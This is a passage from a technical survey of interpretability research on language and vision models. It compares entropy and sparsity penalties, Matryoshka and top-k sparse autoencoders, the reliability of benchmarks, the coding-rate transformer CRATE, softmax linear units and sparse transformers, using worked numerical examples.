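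Both penalties discourage dependence between units, but a unit for a special case always depends on the unit for the general one. Turning the general unit off for "short" removes nearly all of this dependence, reducing the difference between the summed and joint entropy from 0.034 to 0.001 bits. The binary autoencoder penalizes both unit entropies and covariances, and both penalties encourage it to learn gaps like this in general units. Cho and colleagues' feature scores don't measure recall, so they can't detect these gaps.

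Entropy and sparsity penalties have different effects for very common concepts. Suppose the general concept applies to 90% of tokens and the special case to 10%. If the general unit doesn't fire on the special case, its firing rate falls from 90% to 80% and its entropy rises from 0.469 to 0.722 bits. An entropy penalty therefore discourages this gap, while a sparsity penalty still encourages it. However, few concepts of interest apply to more than half of all tokens.

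Counting bits differently would remove the incentive. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging features in trees and sending a specific feature only when its general feature is active. "Starts with s" then takes 0.469 bits. "Short" needs a signal only on the 10% of tokens that start with "s", and is active on a tenth of those, so it adds 0.1 × 0.469 = 0.047 bits. The total is 0.516 bits, which equals the joint entropy and is slightly below the 0.517 bits of the code with a gap. The autoencoder would need information about which concepts are special cases of others. The experiment on digits used dictionaries without trees.

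### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption by changing what the autoencoder has to reconstruct. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, which they named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the hidden state without help from the rest. The first 6,144 had to do the same, and so on up to all 65,536. Training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction errors:

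Σ over m of ‖x − reconstruction from the first m features‖²

Suppose "starts with s" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes later. If the general feature doesn't activate on "short", the smallest dictionary can't reconstruct the "starts with s" direction there, and its error rises. Training therefore favors keeping the general feature active.

At an average L0 of 40, the results were:

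| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Nesting reduced absorption tenfold, but training took about 50% longer. Both autoencoders had the same average number of active features, so a sparser code can't explain the improvement. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't fully solve the problems of sparse autoencoders.

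The two had about the same automated interpretability scores, although absorption was ten times lower in one of them. Such scores are therefore a poor way to detect missing cases. They barely differ because "starts with s" describes the feature with a gap almost as well as the complete one. In the example above, every token that starts with "s" activates the complete feature, and nine in ten activate the feature with a gap.

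### Extra penalties on top-k autoencoders

A top-k autoencoder already limits how many features are active, but Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) found in *Beyond the Hard Budget* that an additional penalty can help. They tested two penalties on the activations before the top-k selection, using autoencoders with 8,192 features on the outputs of three vision models, not language models.

The off-support penalty adds up the activations that the selection is about to discard. It pushes each feature to be either among the strongest on an image or close to zero. The ratio penalty is

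(sum of the activations) / (square root of the sum of their squares)

If n features are equally active and the rest are zero, this ratio is √n, so lowering it concentrates the activity on fewer features. Penalizing the ratio is therefore close to penalizing per-input spread, and neither quantity changes when all the activations are scaled by the same factor. Jacquier and colleagues applied both penalties only to features that the top-k selection had used somewhere in the batch, because the penalties would otherwise push unused features toward zero with nothing to counteract them.

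The monosemanticity score in this table measures how closely the images that activate a feature resemble each other. The values are for k = 64, averaged over three seeds.

| Vision model and images | Score: no penalty | Score: off-support | Score: ratio | Dead: no penalty | Dead: off-support | Dead: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.519 | 0.545 | 0.522 | 140 | 83 | 254 |
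| Supervised ViT, ImageNet | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The off-support penalty raised the average score in all 18 combinations of vision model, dataset and k. The ratio penalty had smaller effects, and the score didn't improve for SigLIP2 on ImageNet at k = 32 or 64. It also tended to increase the number of dead features, while the off-support penalty tended to reduce it. Even 254 dead features are only 3% of the dictionary, and the penalties didn't make reconstruction worse. Concentrating the activity at moderate strength therefore made features cleaner without much collapse. Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength that gave the largest gain in monosemanticity on validation data while preserving reconstruction, so the table shows the penalties at their best.

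This kind of similarity score depends strongly on the model that compares the images, as *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) shows. Pairs of random images had an average cosine of 0.52 in CLIP but 0.07 in DINOv3, so CLIP gives higher scores to any feature. This makes scores from different vision models hard to compare, but comparisons within a row of the table are less affected. A check with image labels also supports the gains. For the supervised model at k = 32, the share of a feature's active images that belong to its most common class rose from 24% to 38% with the off-support penalty and to 31% with the ratio penalty.

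Both measures look only at the images that activate a feature, so they test precision but not recall. A "dog" feature that does not activate on poodles could score as well as one that activates on all dogs, or better. Whether these penalties increase absorption and whether they help on language models are open questions.

### How far to trust the measures

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested recall more directly. They showed a language model texts on which a feature is active, asked it to write similar ones, and measured how often the feature was active on the new texts. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. These failures probably came from the features rather than the new texts. People rated 79% of the new texts that failed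 to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

Thus about 6% of the features with high scores are seriously incomplete. But the test would miss small gaps, since a feature that is inactive only on "short" would still be active on about 90% of similar texts. The test also excluded rare features because they had too few examples, so it can't be used to judge whether rare concepts survive. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, as the absorption results would suggest.

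*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the main quality measures in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Two did badly, namely spurious correlation removal, which tests whether a misled classifier can be corrected, and targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether a change can affect only one class. The same two kinds of test gave conflicting results for Baker and Li's variational autoencoder.

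A useful measure should at least rank a trained autoencoder above one with random weights. Chanin saved checkpoints of four autoencoders during training and scored each checkpoint on both measures. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, so a barely trained autoencoder would score higher than a finished one. With 10 features removed, the first score still fell for two of the four autoencoders. On synthetic data with known features, the first measure was negatively correlated with true quality when many features were removed.

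Relying on either measure therefore seems unwise. Bussmann and colleagues also cite gains on both as evidence for nested dictionaries. The absorption results are better support because the absorption measure tests for one specific fault instead of general quality, although Chanin didn't examine that measure.

The automated interpretability score was at least repeatable. When Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times, the results varied so little that a difference of 0.016 between two autoencoders would be meaningful. But the score couldn't reliably distinguish four similar Matryoshka autoencoders, each trained with three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures could, and four of those measured reconstruction. Anyone comparing autoencoders with slightly different entropy penalties will face the same difficulty, and a single run of each would be weak evidence of which is better.

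Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* whether autoencoders with higher interpretability scores are also more useful for steering, which means forcing a feature on to change what the model writes. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. Another model rated the steered text on whether it showed the intended concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30, so in a random pair of autoencoders, the more interpretable one is better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

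The relationship was clearest for the sparsest autoencoders, with a correlation of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of 520 or more, the correlation was slightly negative but not significantly different from zero. An interpretability score is therefore some evidence of usefulness, mainly when few features are active.

The choice of features mattered more. Wang and colleagues selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by about 52% on average over the best earlier selection method. The correlation between an autoencoder's interpretability and its gain from this method was about zero, and sometimes negative. Autoencoders that already steered well may have had less to gain, which could explain part of this. Still, for someone who wants to control a model, testing each feature's effect on the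 output is a better guide than how well a short description fits the feature.

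## A transformer built to reduce coding rate

While a sparse autoencoder works on a finished language model, the Coding Rate Transformer (CRATE) has compression and sparsity built into its layers. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) designed it for images in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*. Bai and Ma (2024) turned it into a language model and tested its neurons in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*. Automated descriptions mostly fit CRATE's neurons better than they fit the neurons of a GPT-2-style model, but the scores for fit were low for both models, and CRATE predicted text less well. The experiment can't show whether a lower coding rate caused the better fit.

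### Coding rate

The coding rate estimates how many bits it takes to describe a vector when the description only has to be accurate to a given precision. Suppose there are N hidden states with d dimensions, and the average squared error of the descriptions may be at most ε². For states drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, the rate is approximately

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / (Nε²)) K)

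where K is the similarity matrix used for matrix-based entropy. The same quantity can be written as a sum over directions:

R(Z) = ½ Σ log₂(1 + d v_i / ε²)

Here v_i is the average squared value of the states along the i-th principal direction. Directions along which the states stay close to zero add almost nothing.

With the same eight words in two dimensions and ε = 0.1, placing the four animals at (1, 0) and the four tools at (0, 1) gives v_i = 0.5 in both directions and a rate of 2 × ½ log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits. If all eight words are at (1, 0), the rate is ½ log₂ 201 = 3.83 bits.

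Those two codes carry 1 bit and 0 bits of information about the words. The coding rate is higher because the formula treats the states as a Gaussian cloud around zero, so even a constant vector takes bits to describe. Like matrix-based entropy, the coding rate does not depend on the signs of the states. But lengthening one state raises the coding rate, while it can bring matrix-based entropy almost to zero.

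### What the objective rewards

CRATE's objective doesn't simply lower this rate. It assumes that the hidden states lie near K subspaces, each with only p dimensions, and maximizes

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

Rᶜ is the sum of the coding rates of the states' projections onto each subspace, computed with p in place of d. ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in all the states. The objective therefore favors a high total rate, low rates within the subspaces, and sparse states.

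In the example, let the two axes be the subspaces. The values below, apart from the last column, are in bits.

| Positions of the words | Total rate | Sum of subspace rates | Difference | Nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at (1, 0), tools at (0, 1) | 6.66 | 5.67 | 0.99 | 8 |
| The same, rotated by 45 degrees | 6.66 | 5.67 | 0.99 | 16 |
| All at (1, 0) | 3.83 | 3.33 | 0.50 | 8 |
| All at (0.71, 0.71) | 3.83 | 5.67 | −1.85 | 16 |
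| All at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Constant representations score badly because they use only one direction, which keeps the total rate low. The diagonal constant scores worst because it adds to the rates of both subspaces.

Rotating the animal/tool code doesn't change the difference in rates, so only the sparsity term favors the version in which each unit stands for one category. In a longer paper with the same title, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) give this as the reason for adding sparsity. But too strong a sparsity term causes collapse. When λ is above about 0.12, the all-zero representation has the highest score in the table.

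The objective also gives every other split of the words into two groups of four the same score as the animal/tool split. In an information bottleneck, a target variable breaks such ties. Yu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model has to serve many tasks, so its representation should keep nearly all the essential information about the data. The distinctions CRATE learns still depend on the loss used to train it.

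Other objectives also raise total entropy to prevent collapse. Some image tokenizers, which turn pictures into discrete codes, minimize the average conditional entropy of the code minus its marginal entropy. This makes each assignment confident while spreading use over the whole codebook, and is equivalent to maximizing the mutual information between input and code. For the eight words, the one-to-one code scores −3 bits, while the constant code and the coin flip both score 0. *GigaTok* (2025) reports that a tokenizer with 2.9 billion parameters used few of its codes and failed to converge until the researchers added this term. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) pushes continuous representations toward a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, which rules out a constant representation. This distribution is unchanged by rotation, so the target does not favor aligning single units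 with concepts. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) disputes this target.

### One layer, step by step

Each layer of CRATE is supposed to improve an objective made up of coding rates and a sparsity term a little as it processes the input. The training loss contains none of these terms, and ordinary training determines the subspaces.

The attention step should lower the subspace rates. An exact gradient step would require inverting a matrix, so Yu and colleagues approximate it. For each subspace:

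1. Project every token's hidden state onto the subspace.
2. Take the dot products between the projections and turn them into weights with a softmax.
3. Replace each projection with the weighted average of all the projections.
4. Map the averages back to the full space, and combine them with the original hidden states.

This is ordinary multi-head attention, except that the query, key and value matrices of each head are identical.

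The sparsifying step replaces the usual feed-forward block. It tries to write each hidden state z as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary D. In Bai and Ma's language model, the dictionary has four times as many directions as the hidden state has dimensions. The code a starts at zero, and the layer updates it twice:

a ← ReLU(a + η Dᵀ(z − Da) − ηλ)

The layer's output is Da. With Bai and Ma's settings of η = λ = 0.1, and perpendicular directions of length 1, a component of 2 comes out as 0.36 and a component of 0.05 as zero. Two updates therefore remove small components but don't reconstruct larger ones accurately unless training makes the directions longer. The entries of a are the "neurons" that Bai and Ma tried to describe.

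No step directly raises the total rate. Yu and colleagues found that its gradient takes too much compute to calculate, so they rely on the dictionary to preserve the rate. If the dictionary's directions are nearly perpendicular and the code reconstructs the hidden state, the code has about the same rate as the state. Bai and Ma's dictionary has four times as many directions as dimensions, so they can't all be nearly perpendicular. Their model therefore has to rely on accurate reconstruction and the next-token loss to protect against collapse.

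### Whether the layers lower the rate

In the simplest version of CRATE, the attention step raises the subspace rates it should lower. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, traced the problem to the approximation of the gradient. The approximation drops the term that would shrink the states and keeps only a correction term, which makes them grow when used alone. In a test with random subspaces and random tokens, the subspace rate rose at all 12 layers.

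For example, suppose two tokens have values of 2.0 and 1.8 in a one-dimensional subspace. The attention average for each is about 1.92, and adding it to the original values gives 3.92 and 3.72. The tokens are now more alike in relative terms, but with ε = 0.1 the coding rate has risen from 4.25 to 5.26 bits.

Yu and colleagues reported that in models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, both the subspace rate and the number of nonzero entries fell through most layers. Training made these reductions larger. Hu and colleagues instead measured the whole objective, including the total rate, on smaller image datasets. The objective improved over the first nine layers of untrained models but got worse at almost every layer as training went on. They suspect that the ReLU in the sparsifying step also contributes to compression, which would make the two steps hard to separate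 even in principle.

The version closest to the theory is not the most accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the simplest version classified 43.4% correctly. Reversing the sign of the attention step, so that it does lower the rate, raised accuracy to 55.1%. The standard CRATE, which replaces the subspace directions with a freely learned output matrix, reached 62.4%. Bai and Ma's published code also has such a matrix.

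Hu and colleagues also added the objective to the training loss, which makes this experiment the closest to an entropy penalty. Accuracy rose by 0.03 to 1.13 percentage points, and by 0.12 for standard CRATE. They didn't test interpretability.

### The language-model test

Bai and Ma trained CRATE and GPT-2-style models with 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 layers on the Pile, a large collection of English text, after removing copyrighted material. They trained the 12-layer models on 160 billion tokens and the others on 100 billion. CRATE shares matrices within its layers, so it has fewer parameters than a GPT-2-style model of the same depth. With 12 layers, CRATE has 81.2 million parameters and the GPT-2-style model has 123.6 million.

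The scores in the table come from OpenAI's simulation method, with Mistral 7B writing descriptions of the neurons and Llama 2 7B predicting their activity from those descriptions. Each score is an average correlation multiplied by 100. "Mixed" texts are half strongly activating and half random. "Short" texts have 8 tokens instead of 64 and cover many levels of activity, following a method from Anthropic.

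| Layers | Mixed: CRATE | Mixed: GPT-2 | Random: CRATE | Random: GPT-2 | Short: CRATE | Short: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.05 | 4.2 | 6.95 | 1.95 | 11.35 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 3.57 | 8.43 | 1.37 | 11.23 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 7.96 | 5.4 | 6.36 | 3.14 | 10.4 | 8.52 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 6.34 | 5.12 | 2.67 | 8.88 | 8.65 |

The paper's abstract reports a relative improvement of up to 103%. This figure comes from the 6-layer models on random text, where the average correlation rose from 0.031 to 0.064. The number is correct, but a correlation of 0.064 means the descriptions predict almost nothing. It isn't the largest relative gain in the table, because GPT-2's scores on random text were closer to zero with two and three layers. For the 12-layer models, the gains were 92% on random text, 7% on mixed text and 3% on short text. With one layer, GPT-2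 scored higher on all three kinds of text.

Some of the low scores may be due to the weak simulator. When Bai and Ma replaced it with Llama 2 70B, two-layer CRATE averaged 7.25 on mixed text, against 7.1 for GPT-2, so CRATE's advantage nearly disappeared. The advantage also shrank with three layers but not with six. The six-layer averages leave out the last layer, where GPT-2 scored higher. Including that layer would reduce CRATE's lead on mixed text from 2.6 to 1.9 points.

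CRATE also had a higher next-token loss:

| Layers | CRATE | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.06 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 3.55 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 3.46 | 3.11 |

If these losses are in nats, the 3-layer CRATE gave the correct next token about 30% less probability than GPT-2 did, using the geometric mean. The 12-layer CRATE also predicted less well than its counterpart, although its loss was still falling when training ended. These models didn't collapse completely, but their higher loss could mean they lost some useful distinctions. Bai and Ma didn't test whether rare concepts survived.

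### Explanations other than coding rate

Bai and Ma considered whether CRATE's neurons are easier to describe only because it is a worse model. They compared two checkpoints of CRATE, and the earlier one, which had the higher loss, had lower scores, so stopping CRATE early doesn't help. A more relevant comparison would be with a GPT-2 checkpoint whose loss equals CRATE's, but they don't report one. CRATE's smaller size doesn't seem to explain its scores, since the 12-layer CRATE did better on all three measures than a 6-layer GPT-2 with almost the same number of parameters.

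CRATE's neurons were active more often than GPT-2's, so sparsity is not an obvious explanation either. Bai and Ma point out that GPT-2's neurons only add to the hidden state, while CRATE's have to represent all of it. But the difference in activity could also affect the scores, because a rarely active neuron may be inactive in all five random texts used to score it, which leaves little or nothing to correlate. At 6 and 12 layers, CRATE's largest gains were on random text and its smallest were on short texts, which Bai and Ma say favor sparse activity. They attribute this pattern to CRATE's neurons being inactive on irrelevant text, which is also possible.

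On short texts, a sparse autoencoder still found more describable units inside CRATE. Averaged over all layers of the three smallest models, its features scored 16.9, while CRATE's own neurons scored 11.1. On mixed texts, the features scored lower than the neurons, at 6.2 against 7.9. CRATE's neurons also have the advantage that forcing one on introduces no reconstruction error. Bai and Ma show a few cases where this raised the probability of words that fit the neuron's description, but they didn't test the effect systematically.

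The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the attention step from those of the sparsifying step. CRATE differs from GPT-2 in both steps, in its shared matrices, and in how information flows around the neurons. Separating the effects would require at least two more models, one with CRATE's attention and an ordinary feed-forward block, and one with ordinary attention and the sparsifying block. If the second model matched CRATE's scores, the coding rate would be irrelevant to those scores. The researchers would also have to measure the coding rate in each trained model, because Hu and colleagues' results differ from the design.

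### Later work

Later research has mostly focused on efficiency and images. *Token Statistics Transformer* (2024) uses a related coding-rate objective to derive a form of attention that needs less computation, and reports competitive performance on images, language and long sequences. *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective* (2026) modifies that design and tests it on visual tasks. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) combines CRATE's approach with LeJEPA training. Nobody appears to have repeated Bai and Ma's neuron scoring. Their 12-layer, 81-million-parameter model still seems to be the largest CRATE language model with published interpretability scores.

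## Language models trained with sparse internal activity

CRATE changes almost every part of a transformer layer. A simpler way to get readable neurons keeps most of the layer and makes each token activate only a few neurons in the feed-forward blocks. This lowers per-input spread, usually without an entropy term. In one recent experiment, sparse neurons were far easier to describe than those of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. But that experiment used a small model trained on children's stories, and earlier work found that concepts can stay hidden or mixed together even when activity looks sparse.

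### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce superposition in Anthropic's language models. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Most neurons then take part in several features, which makes them polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues replaced the activation function, which turns each neuron's input into its activity, with one that weakens such combinations:

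SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the vector of inputs to all the neurons in a block. The softmax gives neuron i the weight exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j), so the weights add up to 1 and a neuron with a large input takes weight away from the others. With four neurons, the effects are:

| Inputs | Activity after SoLU | Per-input spread before (bits) | Per-input spread after (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
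| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 | 1.72 | 1.10 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 | 2 |

A pattern on a single neuron barely changes. In the second row, the strong neurons suppress the weak ones. In the last row, the spread stays the same, but the pattern shrinks to a quarter of its size.

Used alone, this function seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by following the function with layer normalization, which subtracts the average activity and divides by the standard deviation. The prediction loss of the resulting models, which had up to 50 billion parameters, differed from that of ordinary models by only about 0.01 nats in most cases.

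To test interpretability, three of the researchers rated 60 random neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron reading about 20 passages on which it was strongly active, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable in the sparse models, compared with about 35% in the ordinary ones. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 42% and 33%, a difference of about five neurons in 60 that could easily be due to chance.

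Sparsity may not explain the whole improvement. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the other two.

### How normalization kept concepts hidden

Layer normalization also undoes part of SoLU's effect. Suppose a block has eight neurons. If one neuron has an input of 4 and the rest have 0, its activity after SoLU is 3.55. If four neurons have an input of 1 and the rest have 0, each of the four has an activity of 0.18. The second pattern is about ten times shorter than the first, so someone reading the neurons would probably ignore it. But layer normalization rescales both patterns to the same length before the next layer receives them.

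Elhage and colleagues suspect that normalization let their models keep features spread over many neurons, which is called superposition. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after normalization than before it. This check covered one neuron and wasn't blinded, but it fits the recovery in performance, which could be explained by normalization restoring superposition that the models needed to predict well.

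The raters couldn't detect the hidden features, because they saw only strong activations from before the normalization. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about this way of rating neurons. A neuron can respond to one concept when strongly active and to many others when weakly active, especially if the training method favors clean strong activations. They still considered the new function an improvement, because it let them understand neurons in the first layer they had made almost no progress with before.

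### Why very sparse neurons can still mix concepts

Anthropic's researchers then tried stricter limits, including models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because no feature can be a combination of neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable. The researchers concluded that training with cross-entropy, the usual next-token loss, often favors polysemantic neurons even when activity is as sparse as possible.

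Their example has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together. Each feature determines the next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly when A occurs and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If the neuron is on for either A or B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so the model predicts better when the neuron mixes two features.

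Adding an entropy penalty to this example doesn't help. In bits, the loss is 2 minus the neuron's entropy, because every bit the neuron carries is a bit the model no longer has to guess. With a penalty of λ times the entropy, the total is

2 − (1 − λ) × entropy

When λ is below 1, the best neuron is the one with the highest entropy, which is on for two features. When λ is above 1, the best neuron is one that never changes. The neuron that represents only A is never the single best solution.

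A penalty on how often the neuron is on would work better here. If the penalty is μ times the share of inputs on which the neuron is on, the totals are 1.19 + 0.25μ bits for the neuron that responds to A, 1 + 0.5μ for the neuron that responds to A and B, and 2 for a neuron that is always off. The neuron for A has the lowest total when μ is between about 0.76 and 3.2, although its prediction loss is 0.19 bits higher than that of the neuron for A and B. So even in a model this small, penalizing activity and penalizing entropy can have different effects on what a neuron represents.

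The example also depends on having fewer neurons than features. With four neurons, one for each feature, the model could predict perfectly without mixing features. Real text has far more than four useful features, but the example suggests combining sparse activity with a much wider layer.

### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this with a five-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each feed-forward block computes

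output = V_out × TopK(ReLU(V_in × x))

Each block keeps only the K largest activations for each token, as in a top-k autoencoder. The main model has K = 8 and M = 32, where M is the ratio of neurons in a block to dimensions in the hidden state. The hidden state has 256 dimensions, so each block has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active on any token. An ordinary transformer usually has M = 4 and no limit on the number of active neurons.

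With eight active neurons, per-input spread can't exceed log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whereas 8,192 equally active neurons would have a spread of 13 bits. As with sparse autoencoders, marginal entropy can still be high, because the choice of which eight neurons are active can alone carry up to about 89 bits per token in each block.

Korznikov and colleagues scored 100 random neurons with a version of the detection test. They used GPT-4o-mini and 20 passages per neuron, half of which activated the neuron. The score is the average share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

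| Model | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, M = 1 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Ordinary, M = 4, same prediction loss as the sparse model | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Ordinary, M = 32, same width as the sparse model | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, M = 32, K = 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The second row is a standard model that predicts equally well, a comparison the CRATE experiment lacked. Korznikov and colleagues report a 43% gain over this model, but they calculate it from scores that include the 0.5 expected from guessing. With that 0.5 subtracted, the score rises from 0.105 to 0.366, which is about three and a half times as high. The third row shows that extra width explains only a small part of the gain.

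The researchers also looked at 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific pattern for every one. One is active on loud noises, another on verbs of planning and another on phrases such as "learned a lesson". Some are much narrower, such as one active on "from" in phrases like "tired from playing" and one active on the colon or dash before a surprising object appears. These patterns are easy to describe, but they are closer to stock phrases of children's stories than to concepts a person would look for in a larger model.

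Like many of the earlier scores, this one is a poor measure of recall, because the passages on which a neuron is inactive rarely contain its concept. Korznikov and colleagues also don't test whether the model has lost rare concepts, though its prediction loss shows no sign of a general collapse.

### What sparsity cost

The sparse model needed eight times as many feed-forward neurons as the ordinary model with the same loss. To see how width and sparsity trade off, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with M from 1 to 64 and K of 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. They fitted the formula

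loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

Doubling the width lowers the predicted loss by 2.6%, and reducing K from 64 to 8 raises it by 3.2%. Making the layer about 2.3 times wider would offset that increase. Based on this, Korznikov and colleagues suggest that larger models might become highly sparse without predicting any worse.

The formula is only approximate even within the experiment. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, but the measured loss was 1.466. That error is more than half the predicted effect of reducing K from 64 to 8. Extending the formula from five-layer models trained on children's stories to large models trained on general text would be much riskier.

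Extra width also has diminishing value when K is small, because some neurons stop activating. These dead neurons made up 3.5% of the main model. The share was 22.9% with M = 64 and K = 8, even though training regularly gave inactive neurons new random weights.

### Following a prediction through a few neurons

Sparse activity also makes it easier to trace a prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues found 11 feed-forward neurons that kept about 95% of this probability when all the others were set to zero. Removing only those 11 reduced the probability to about 20% of its original value. One of them seemed to represent hunger. When the researchers forced its activity strongly negative, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

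Across 16 prompts, a median of 12 neurons kept at least 95% of the probability. For one prompt, 50 neurons weren't enough. For another, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but the prediction kept 90% of its probability without them, so other neurons must carry much of the same information.

These sets are small partly because few neurons are active. If each of the ten words in the first prompt is one token, at most 400 activations in the whole network are nonzero. A comparison with ordinary models of equal loss would show how much smaller the sets become, but Korznikov and colleagues don't report one. The sets also leave the attention heads intact, so they explain only part of the computation.

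The output of each sparse block is exactly a sum of at most eight known vectors, so researchers can also use the model to test methods that look for such vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of one block, with the correct number of features and the correct K. The average cosine between a neuron's true vector and the closest learned feature was only 0.465, compared with about 0.24 for random directions. A transcoder, which works from the block's input, reached 0.709. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct hidden states well without finding the units that the model uses.

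### Compression that makes neurons polysemantic

In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues compressed the sparse block to see whether its clear neurons would become mixed:

1. They took the middle layer's feed-forward block, with its 8,192 neurons.
2. They trained a block with 1,024 neurons and no limit on activity to produce the same outputs from the same inputs.
3. For each neuron in the sparse block, they measured which neurons in the small block were active at the same time, and how strongly.

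The small block reproduced the outputs fairly accurately, with a squared error of about 8% of their size. For a typical neuron in the sparse block, 80% of the associated activity was in about 20 neurons of the small block. A typical neuron in the small block drew 80% of its activity from about 150 neurons of the sparse one. One neuron in the small block combined four unrelated patterns: body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

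The weights were mixed in a similar way. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons that contributed to each neuron in the small block. The cosine similarity between this average and the neuron's actual weights was about 0.6, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the neurons. Features that often occurred together also tended to share neurons.

This result suggests that compression doesn't always lead to clear concepts. The small block had to preserve nearly everything the sparse block computed while using an eighth of the neurons, and its neurons became polysemantic. Similarly, in the eight-word example, each word can have its own on/off unit, or three units can jointly encode all eight. An entropy penalty compresses differently, because it encourages a model to discard information instead of packing the same information into fewer neurons. But if a model still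 needs most of its information to predict well, a penalty that leaves fewer units in use could also make those units polysemantic.

The small block had both fewer neurons and no limit on how many could be active. Training one block with 8,192 neurons and no limit, and another with 1,024 neurons and K = 8, would show how much each change contributes.

All 35 models share one random seed, and the confidence intervals in the table reflect only the choice of neurons to score. A new seed could therefore shift the results beyond those intervals, though it probably wouldn't reverse a gap as large as the one between 0.605 and 0.866. It is harder to know whether the gap would persist in a model of general text, where many more concepts compete for each neuron. Korznikov and colleagues have released all the models, so other researchers can at least test recall and rare concepts.

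### Sparse dictionaries inside the model

Besides making neurons sparse, researchers can insert a sparse code between a model's existing parts. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman replaced the output of a feed-forward block or attention head with a combination of a few vectors from a learned codebook. The block adds this combination to the hidden state, so the codebook limits what each block can contribute but doesn't directly limit what later blocks can read from the accumulated hidden state.

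Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* that Tamkin and colleagues found interpretable features and could use them to steer models of up to 410 million parameters. But a large learned codebook at every layer takes a lot of memory and computation. Learned codebooks would have increased the size of the model that Mack and colleagues studied from 1.3 billion to 4.5 billion parameters.

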